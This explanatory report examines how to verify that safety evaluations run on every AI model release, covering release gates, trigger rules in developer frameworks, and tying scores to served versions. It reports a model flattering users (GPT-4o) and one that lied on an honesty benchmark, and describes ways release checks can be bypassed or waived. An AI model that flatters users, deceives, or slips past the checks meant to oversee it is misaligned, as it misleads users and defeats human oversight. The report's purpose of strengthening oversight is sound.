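# Verifying that safety evaluations run on every AI model release

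## What it means for a safety evaluation to run on every release

A safety evaluation is a defined set of tests of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or tends to do, that might cause harm, with a rule for scoring the answers. One evaluation may consist of a few hundred questions about dangerous pathogens, another of requests the model should refuse. Large AI developers promise to run such evaluations before they release a model. They release often, and many releases are changed versions of a model already in use, with retrained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a rewritten instruction or a different filter. Verifying that safety evaluations run on every release means finding out, for each version that reached users, whether the tests ran, exactly what they ran on, and whether the result affected the decision to release. Whether the tests measure danger well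 is a separate question, since a developer could run poor tests on every release.

### From candidate to served system

The release pipeline consists of the automated and human steps that take a model from training to users. It starts with a release candidate, a specific version of a model and its settings that somebody proposes to give to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such pipeline. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

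At OpenAI, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then merged them into one updated model, the candidate. Staff ran automated evaluations of its mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced model designers talked with it to judge how it felt to use. Safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, could block the launch. Staff used evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. A small number of users then tried the candidate, and staff decided whether to launch it. GPT-4o went through five such major updates in about a year.

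Each evaluation run should leave an evaluation record, a stored account of what was tested, what it was tested with, when, and the result. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a machine-readable form with six fields: the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In the paper's worked example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under attack. The evidence field holds the address of the log and a digest of the model, a short value computed from a file's bytes that in practice changes if any byte changes. The digest ties the score to one particular model. A verifier also needs the date and the number of items run, which the example omits but the context field could hold.

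A release gate is a step that allows or blocks a release based on the evidence it receives. Teams building ordinary software have long used such gates, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) extends them to applications built on language models. TFX, Google's open-source toolkit for building machine-learning pipelines, provides a clear example. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes a program called the Evaluator, which "blesses" a newly trained model if it is good enough for production. A second program, the Pusher, checks for this blessing before copying the model to the system that serves users.

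AI companies rely partly on human judgment to decide whether to release a model, and they sometimes decide not to. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A blocked release is good evidence that safety concerns can affect a decision, but weak evidence about the releases that went ahead.

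Users interact with a served system, which includes more than the model's weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists the software that acts between the end of training and the answer a user sees: prompt templates, input and output filters, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run) and the serving programs. A provider can change any of these without telling anyone. The paper cites an old measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no version to roll back to and no public list of changes. The drop shows that a product name doesn't identify one fixed system, but it isn't evidence about safety or about which tests OpenAI ran.

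### Having an evaluation, passing it, and running it every time

Take an invented developer that puts 40 versions in front of users in a year, roughly one every nine days. Six are new models and 14 are weight updates to existing ones. The other 20 leave the weights alone and change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), a safety classifier (a second model that screens requests or answers) or the routing (the rules that send a request to one model or another). The developer requires four evaluations:

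| Evaluation | Items |
|---|---|
| Biology: knowledge useful for making a biological weapon | 300 |
| Cyber: ability to attack computer systems | 200 |
| Harmful requests: whether the model refuses them | 1,000 |
| Acceptance of oversight: whether the model lets people correct it or shut it down | 100 |

One full set is 1,600 items.

Suppose the head of safety makes three claims about the cyber evaluation. The first is that it exists, which is true if a code repository contains its 200 items and a scoring rule. The second is that the score stays within the developer's limit whenever an engineer runs the evaluation. The third is that the release process runs it on every candidate. The first two claims could both be true in a year when one engineer ran the evaluation once, in January, and nobody ran it on the other 39 versions.

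The claims also need different evidence. Anyone with access to the repository can confirm that the evaluation exists, and anyone with access to a model can run it and see it pass. Neither check examines the release process. To support the third claim, that the evaluation runs on every release, a verifier has to compare the list of releases with the list of runs and look for releases that have no run. Auditors similarly distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that has operating effectiveness, meaning that it worked throughout the period under audit.

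The GPT-4o case shows that a company can study a risk without testing its releases for it. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance and on models mirroring their users, but, as OpenAI admits, that work was not yet part of the deployment process, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluations and the small user trial looked good, and OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A sycophancy test built from the research might also have missed the problem, but nobody could find out before launch because the process didn't include one.

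### The property in symbols

The thing to be verified, then, is a statement about every served version. In words: for every served version *v*, and every evaluation *e* required for *v*, there is a record *r* of that evaluation whose identity matches *v*, which is complete, which the developer accepted, and which dates from before the release. In symbols:

∀ v ∈ S, ∀ e ∈ Req(v), ∃ r ∈ R : eval(r) = e ∧ id(r) = id(v) ∧ complete(r) ∧ accepted(r) ∧ t(r) < t(v)

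Here S is the set of versions that users reached, Req(v) is the set of evaluations that the developer's policy requires for v, and R is the set of evaluation records. eval(r) is the evaluation that record r reports, and id gives a version's identity, which is the combination of its weights, system prompt, classifiers, routing and inference settings. A record is complete if it covers every item in the evaluation. It is accepted if the result met a rule that the developer set beforehand. For a test of dangerous abilities, the rule may allow a high score if stronger safeguards are in place, so "accepted" need not mean "harmless". The last condition compares when the developer accepted the result with when the version was released.

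"Passes when called" means that every record of the cyber evaluation shows an acceptable score. A developer with only one record, or none, can meet that condition. The property instead requires an accepted record for every version in S, so a missing record violates it. Candidates that the gate blocked are outside S and need no accepted record.

Even so, there is an easy way to satisfy the property. If Req(v) is empty, no evaluation can be missing, and the statement holds for v whatever the developer did. Suppose the invented developer requires its four evaluations for new models only. The property then needs 6 × 4 = 24 records and holds for the other 34 versions without a single test. If the developer required all four for every version, it would need 160 records and 64,000 item results. Both developers could say truthfully that they ran every required evaluation on every release. A verifier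 therefore has to obtain Req from a written policy that predates the release and read it as carefully as the records. (A run that tested nothing and still reported success, a vacuous pass, is a related trick of logic inside a single evaluation.)

It is easy to write release software that requires no evaluations. TensorFlow's reference documentation for the Pusher lists both blessings as optional inputs that default to "None", so a team can write a release step that has no evaluation result to check. People can also waive a requirement. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that its chief executive, Sam Altman, once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati called the statement incorrect and said she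 did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit, and it concerns what she heard, not whether a model was released without review. But if people had acted on such an exemption, there would have been no failed test on record, because the requirement itself would have been removed.

Each clause of the property can also fail alone. At the invented developer the failures might look like this:

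| Clause | A failure that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every served version | An engineer edits the system prompt directly on the servers. Users reach a 41st version, and the release list still shows 40. |
| Every required evaluation | Somebody tidies a configuration file and deletes the line that starts the oversight evaluation. |
| There is a record | The biology run crashes before it writes anything, and the release continues. |
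| The identity matches | The team tests the full-precision weights and serves a quantized copy. |
| The record is complete | The cyber run stops after 120 of 200 items and reports the average of those 120. |
| The developer accepted it | The harmful-requests score misses the limit and a dashboard turns red, but nothing connects the dashboard to the release step. |
| It dates from before release | The biology run finishes four days after users get the model. |

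Most of these cases leave behind something that looks like evidence. Four of the seven leave a file with a score in it, and in the first two there may be nothing wrong with the other runs. The identity clause is probably the easiest to break without noticing, since evaluation and serving usually happen on different machines under different settings. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) call it a core gap that developers rarely bind their training and release claims cryptographically to the files those claims describe.

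Some designs try to enforce several clauses at once. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-impact generative systems, has the release step assemble one record from digests of the model and its policies, the risk limits, the versions of the evaluators, the open findings and an expiry date. Two independent approvers, one for security and one for safety, sign the record, and the candidate stays offline if any check fails. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), about a small model with 4 billion parameters, also checks the serving program. The program must report the candidate's digest, and its answers must agree with the earlier ones on at least 75% of up to eight test tasks. This checks what users would reach, though six matching answers out of eight is weak evidence of sameness, and the project is concerned with exam accuracy rather than danger.

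### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security researchers faced a very similar problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out how to stop a malicious user's program from reaching data above that user's clearance. Its central concept was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of authorized uses. The list can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. A release gate can use the same kind of table. For the invented developer, it has 40 rows, one per version, and four columns, one per evaluation. The gate may release a version only if each required cell in that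 version's row holds an accepted record.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. His example of a system that failed the second requirement was GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But every program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state that suspended the hardware's check. Anderson pointed out that if the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it too large to meet the third requirement.

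He concluded that any program allowed to run with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamper-proof and open to complete testing. By the same reasoning, if a developer has an emergency route around its release gate, that route and everyone who can use it are part of the gate. The size requirement also applies to release gates. Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 392 million lines of code in a reference AI stack of 48 open-source projects and the packages they pull in, which is more than any auditor will read. An auditor could read a short program that compares digests and looks up records, which is a good reason to keep the gate separate from the rest of the pipeline.

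Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* broadened the second requirement and called it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. AI releases have similar periods outside normal operation. When OpenAI saw how GPT-4o was behaving, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began returning to the previous version on Monday, so the served system changed twice under pressure. OpenAI does not mention whether anyone evaluated the new prompt before users received it. Acting fast was surely right, but a strict reading of complete mediation would still require an evaluation record for that prompt, or a rule written in advance for what an emergency change may skip.

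Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded from the principle that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. For releases, this means that id(r) must equal id(v). They added that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

The analogy is imperfect here because a processor can check a memory address every time a program uses one, but nobody can put 1,600 questions to a model, let alone complete weeks of expert testing, at the instant of release. A release gate therefore nearly always relies on a stored result, such as the TFX blessing or an evaluation record. Being sceptical of that result means asking what has changed since the run. Under *SAGE*'s strict rule, any material change cancels the approval and requires a new evaluation and new signatures. Saltzer and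 Schroeder were less strict about their own principles, which they thought "serve best as warnings". They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble that the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant.

A release gate is harder to make tamper-proof than Anderson's monitor. Anderson was defending against a user of the machine, and he could assign the security-related programs to cleared people working in a controlled environment. The developer's own engineers and executives are best placed to weaken a release gate, and many of them have good reasons to change it in an ordinary week. Requiring two independent signatures makes it harder to change the gate unnoticed, but does little if senior leadership instructs staff to let a model skip the gate entirely.

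## Which changes must trigger an evaluation

A release gate can check only the changes that reach it. A developer's trigger is the rule that decides which changes start an evaluation. At the invented developer, 20 of the year's 40 versions changed only the system prompt, a safety classifier or the routing, and whether those 20 needed any tests depends on the trigger. In the notation above, the trigger determines Req(v), so a version it doesn't cover passes by default.

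### How a change escapes

Release software usually starts jobs automatically when an engineer saves a new file of weights or merges an edit into the code repository. A rule determines which jobs start. It may depend on the changed file's location, a label the engineer picks ("new model", "minor update", "configuration"), or a measurement such as a benchmark score.

Each kind of rule misses some changes. A rule based on file locations misses anything the developer keeps elsewhere, such as a system prompt in a settings database that staff can edit in seconds. A rule based on labels relies on engineers to choose the label that requires three days of testing, even when they are in a hurry to release. A rule based on scores misses any change that nobody measured.

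Scores also need to be compared with those of the last version evaluated. Suppose the developer re-evaluates whenever a benchmark score rises by more than 5 points, and each of its 14 weight updates adds 2. If staff compare each update only with the one before, the model gains 28 points without an evaluation. Comparing it with the last evaluated version triggers an evaluation at every third update, when the gain reaches 6 points.

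Developers can change what users get in more ways than most release processes anticipate. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes into three layers:

- The model layer covers retraining, quantization and distillation (training one model to imitate another).
- The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools, the documents a system looks up before answering, the computation it may spend on an answer, and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model.
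- The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface sold under the same name, and swaps from one model to another in mid-conversation.

A provider can also point an existing name at a new model. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek moved the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases. Other companies can add their own changes. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks. An evaluation triggered only when somebody registers a new model would miss most of the changes on this list.

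### Trigger rules in company frameworks and the EU Code

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on severe harm from AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It covers a new or changed deployment if there is "a plausible chance" that the system will reach one of the policy's capability thresholds, unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. Its examples of covered deployments include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Every covered model must go through a set of automated evaluations.

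The last example is partly circular, because somebody has to notice the unexpected increase before the rule requires the tests designed to find it. General benchmarks might reveal it, but they could miss a fine-tuned model's improvement if it improved only at biology. A footnote adds that if OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model below its "High" threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the policy applies.

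This wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version.

Google has narrowed the conditions under which a later version of a model needs a further risk assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required one if the version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because a material change might undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, turns that reason into a second condition, so an assessment is required only if Google also believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification". A version can therefore be much more capable and still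 need no new assessment, if Google judges that the old justification holds. This is a smaller change than the new wording suggests, since the 2025 text already let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate".

The 2026 text describes a better method. After a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial, general training), Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. It looks at the new version's size, origin and benchmark scores, and may also run lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. But adding a new system prompt or tool involves no training run, so there is no obvious time to make the comparison.

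The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises periodic Risk Reports on the safety of the company's models at the time of publication. A footnote to its industry-wide recommendations says that a developer might cover a broad category of models in one analysis, "such that there isn't a new analysis needed for each release". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also describes a trigger for individual models, with a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". In May the company revised its approach to "off-cycle updates" about individual models.

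An earlier Anthropic policy also required evaluations at least every three months. The company reported that it had once missed the deadline by three days, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A big advantage of a fixed schedule is that nobody has to classify changes. On its own, though, a six-month interval would let the invented developer release about 20 versions between evaluations.

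The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, ties its trigger to a document called the Model Report. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary of its compliance with the Code, OpenAI updates the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Google's second condition is very similar.

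For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether an update is due. It can decide against one if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, but this wording does not commit OpenAI to testing every updated model.

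These rules rely heavily on words such as "material" and "significant", and Abraham and Bucknall object that policies rarely tie them to a measured change in behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative amount of computing power for deciding when a modification is substantial, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many system-layer changes. A verifier can't use a log to check whether a change was "material", though vague wording is defensible because nobody can list in advance every change that will matter. The best substitute for a precise rule is probably a dated, signed note for each change that the developer decided not to evaluate, giving the reason and the earlier evaluation it relied on.

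### Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1

Two disputes show how much depends on classification. Both accounts come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and is openly critical of them.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the model was safe to release. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate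 model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

The timing makes that inference plausible but doesn't prove it. A system can also score higher with unchanged weights if it spends more computation on each answer. Either way, Google's first reply didn't address the trigger in its own rule. The 2025 framework, then in force, called for an evaluation when performance increased materially, and this score had risen by a factor of 2.7. Google's second reply may well be true, in which case tests did run before launch. But Google didn't name the tests or the version it tested, so nobody outside the company could check whether users received that version.

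xAI's case is different because the evaluation did run. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

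In terms of the property, xAI had a record for this model, and the dispute is over whether the result was acceptable. The answer depends on when xAI decided to exempt coding models. If xAI wrote the exemption down before anyone saw the score, the exemption was a rule, though a questionable one, since a coding model can often edit files and run commands. If xAI decided afterwards, it waived a failed test. A verifier should therefore ask for the dates of exemptions as well as test runs.

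### Capability, drift and component triggers

To replace the vague wording, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Evaluate the system again in full |
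| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated limit, for example in meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes the system prompt, a classifier, document retrieval, routing, tools, the computation allowed per answer or the tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to verify because software can detect a changed system prompt, for example, by comparing two files. The trigger would also have covered a Deep Think update that only gave the model more computation per answer, regardless of which weights Google was using.

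However, it requires disclosure rather than testing. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt and the model starts answering questions it used to refuse, the provider must log the edit, but it must run a full evaluation only if somebody runs the safety prompts and notices the difference. The capability trigger is therefore circular in the same way as OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant increases". Quantization also falls outside the component list, because the proposal treats it as a change to the model. A quantized copy would need a new evaluation only if a benchmark or the safety prompts revealed a large enough change.

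Because the drift trigger depends on the average change across a model's answers, it can prompt an evaluation after a harmless change and miss a dangerous one. A friendlier tone would shift thousands of answers slightly, while a model that had begun to answer one dangerous question would barely move the average.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge several weaknesses in their scheme. Their numerical limits are only illustrations, and setting real ones would require deciding which behaviours matter. Providers could tune their systems to the known prompts while letting behaviour change on others. Rotating the prompts, or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The scheme also works best for hosted services, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them without the original developer knowing.

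### Finding and testing every route

A written trigger only describes what the pipeline should do when something changes. A verifier still has to find out what it actually does, which takes four steps.

The verifier first lists every route by which a user's experience can change. To find these routes, the verifier can start with an answer on a user's screen and trace back to the components that shaped it, where each gets its settings, and which people and programs can edit those settings. The three layers above make a good checklist. The list should include emergency fixes, experiments on a small share of users, model names that can be reassigned to a new model, and copies of the model that other companies host. The verifier can then check a month of changes from the servers' own logs against the list to find routes it missed.

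A table then lists the evaluations the policy requires for each type of change. The policy's owner should sign the table before any trial begins, because people tend to claim exceptions once they have seen the results.

Then the verifier sends one harmless change of each type down each route. These must be real changes on the production routes, since a rehearsal in a test environment gives little evidence about production. For instance, an engineer can save a weights file again with a note in its header, which alters the file's digest without changing the model's behaviour. The staff who label changes shouldn't know which one is the trial, but someone senior should know and be able to reverse it.

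Finally, the verifier records what started. Each run's log has to name the trial change, or a routine nightly run could look like a response to it. Results for the invented developer might look like this, with the last three columns giving the number of test items that the pipeline scheduled:

| Trial change | Required evaluations | Scheduled release | Emergency fix | Experiment on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
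| Weights file saved again with a note in its header | All four: 1,600 items | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Comma added to the system prompt | Harmful requests and oversight: 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier's cut-off moved from 0.700 to 0.701 | Harmful requests: 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One staff account routed to another model | Harmful requests: 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on the length of the model's reasoning raised by one token | Biology and cyber: 500 | 500 | Change refused | 0 |

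Six of the 15 trials started the required evaluations, eight started none, and in the remaining one the emergency route refused the change. The last column is all zeros, so the tool for running experiments probably bypasses the pipeline. The routing row is also all zeros, which suggests that nobody wrote a rule for routing. The single zero for an emergency edit to the system prompt may be deliberate, so the verifier should ask for the written exception. A refusal is a good result if the policy bars that kind of change from the route.

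Trials of this kind work better for testing rules about components than rules about capability. Under Google's policy, changing a comma should never trigger a full assessment, so the tester can at most check that the first comparison starts and that the process correctly stops there. To learn whether a real jump in capability would trigger the full assessment, the tester needs a candidate with a deliberate fault.

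### The cost of evaluating everything

The simplest rule is that any change triggers every evaluation. Nobody has to classify changes or argue about how to classify them, and for automated tests the rule may add less work than people expect. Suppose the invented developer's 20 smaller changes were 12 edits to the system prompt, five to classifiers and three to routing. Under the table above, a year's releases would need 53,200 item results, compared with 64,000 if every version were run on the full set. Classifying the changes would save only 17% of the item results, and each wrong label would risk a missed evaluation.

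OpenAI distinguishes its automated evaluations, which it wants to keep up with frequent releases, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave) and laboratory studies. No developer could repeat weeks of that work every nine days. Requiring such extensive testing for trivial edits would also give staff a regular reason to use the emergency route.

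A shorter set of tests for small changes is a sensible compromise, as long as the developer knows what it can detect. A random tenth of each evaluation comes to 160 items in all. If the 20 smaller changes use this set and the others use the full one, the year's total falls to 35,200 items.

A short set of requests can catch a collapse in refusals, but passing it is weak evidence that a small change made nothing worse. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests, and an edit to the system prompt raises that to 3%. If the short set contains 100 such requests and four or more failures start the full evaluation, it will miss the change about 65% of the time. The full set of 1,000 requests, with a limit of 20 failures, would miss it only about 2% of the time.

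The short set should therefore run on every change, however minor it seems, and its results should help decide whether the full set runs. This mostly removes the circularity in the capability triggers, because the developer always has some measurement before making that decision. Staff should draw new items each time, so that nobody can tune the system to them, and test the new version and the last fully evaluated one on the same items. A full run at fixed intervals would catch slow declines that the short set missed. In an emergency, the developer could run the 160 items before the fix goes out and the full set within a day, if its policy already allowed this.

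## Tying an evaluation result to the exact version released

Even when a model change triggers every required evaluation, the scores can still come from a version that is never released. Training software saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, as it runs. Staff make variants for research, and other teams compress the model or rewrite its system prompt, sometimes while an evaluation is under way. Readers can't tell a score for one of these versions from a score for the released one unless the evaluation record identifies the version tested.

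### How a genuine score ends up on the wrong version

The most familiar mismatch is testing an earlier checkpoint than the one released. If experts test a model for three weeks while training continues, their findings apply to a version that is three weeks out of date at release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI commonly ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the models it released, and that OpenAI considered the two practically the same. That may have been true, but nobody outside the company could compare them.

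Developers also keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the released model's safeguards. A team that mistakenly runs its harmful-requests evaluation on such a variant will get an alarming score and will probably notice the error. Mistakenly measuring biological knowledge on a model that refuses the questions is harder to spot, because the low score looks like a lack of knowledge.

A model can also run at a different numerical precision in service than in testing, particularly when another company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published, in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. A customer who reads a safety score measured on one service can't tell whether it applies to the other.

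Evaluation results also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, compares the model on the claude.ai website with the same model on the programming interface without a system prompt. Safety instructions in the website's prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Testing both is the right practice because a business that uses the programming interface without a system prompt doesn't get those instructions.

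Sometimes a reader can't match a report to a model because the names differ. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

### Testing another version on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Abraham and Bucknall report that its system card describes the evaluations as run on the final released snapshot. Anthropic was the only one of the nine providers they studied that named the evaluated version by a fixed identifier customers can also call. They counted this as a partial success because some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest across several internal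 snapshots, including variants without safeguards.

Anthropic has kept this approach in newer cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and its July card for Opus 5 both state that results come from the final snapshot with safeguards "unless specified otherwise". The main exception for Opus 5 is chemical and biological risk, where Anthropic tested several snapshots and a helpful-only version and reported the highest score on each evaluation. Anthropic also tested several snapshots before Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of 1,000 transcripts sampled from that model's dangerous-capability tests, drawn from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one.

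Developers have good reason to test a model without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail and a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on computer systems, Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most evaluations. With safeguards on, the two performed about equally, so a developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would have missed the increase.

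Suppose the invented developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model answers more than 60% of the biology questions correctly. An early snapshot scores 52%, the final snapshot 47%, and a helpful-only variant of the final snapshot 58%. The cautious choice is to report 58%, the highest score, which shows that every version tested falls below the threshold. If the team had tested only the early snapshot, they couldn't treat its 52% as the maximum for the final model, because later training can add knowledge. For refusal tests, the cautious choice is to report the worst result, and the team always has to test the released version because users depend on its particular safeguards.

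The Opus 5 card contains an example of the riskier kind of substitution. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, and sometimes slightly better. Partly because of Opus 5's weaknesses on longer tasks, Anthropic still judged it the weaker model and below the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. For example, the card describes a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, and in one it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs.

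Those two attempts used an early snapshot of Opus 5, and its failure is weak evidence that the final model would also fail. That matters because the failure supports a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic discloses that it used an early snapshot and says it saw similar problems in several other instances, so its judgment doesn't depend on this experiment alone. Repeating the project with the released version would still have provided better evidence.

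A test on a stand-in can't satisfy the condition id(r) = id(v), because the record identifies the stand-in, which is intentionally different from the released version. The developer's policy should therefore state in advance which evaluations may use a stand-in. Each such record should include the identities of both versions, how staff made one from the other, and why they used the stand-in.

### Equal weights, unequal behaviour

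Testing the right weights isn't always enough, because the programs that run a model also affect its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the faults to infrastructure alone and mentions no change to any model's weights.

One routing fault, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to the model through Google Cloud.

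Another fault, a configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third fault is the clearest case of software changing a model's behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and a sampling program picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, moved some of the work to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the sampling program sometimes left that token out.

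In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote its sampling code and removed a workaround it had added in December 2024. This exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, but the evaluations it ran didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company describes worse answers rather than harmful ones, but the most likely token is sometimes the first word of a refusal, so a fault like this could in principle affect safety too.

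### From component digests to one identity

A version's identity, as defined earlier, therefore has to cover the serving software too. Digests make this practical. With SHA-256, a common method of computing them, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The developer can build an identity for a whole served system in four steps:

1. Compute a digest of every component that can affect an answer. Large models come as many files of weights, and each file gets its own digest.
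2. List the components and their digests in a text file, the manifest, in a fixed order and format. Without a fixed format, two identical systems could produce different manifests.
3. Compute a digest of the manifest. A change to any component changes its line in the manifest, and so changes this value too.
4. Put the manifest's digest in the evaluation record, and keep the manifest itself where a verifier can read it.

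Suppose the invented developer evaluates a candidate whose system prompt includes the line "Refuse requests for help with making weapons." Before release, someone who is worried about blocking harmless questions changes it to "Refuse requests for help with making illegal weapons." The digests might look like this (the values are invented and shortened):

| Component | Evaluated version | Released version |
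|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41e7 | 9c41e7 |
| Tokenizer | 30fa92 | 30fa92 |
| System prompt | 5e0b16 | c7d2a8 |
| Safety classifier and its cut-off | a18d44 | a18d44 |
| Routing rules | 77c3f0 | 77c3f0 |
| Inference settings, including precision | e25b09 | e25b09 |
| Serving program and compiler | 1b96dd | 1b96dd |
| Digest of the manifest | 8f3a61 | 21be5c |

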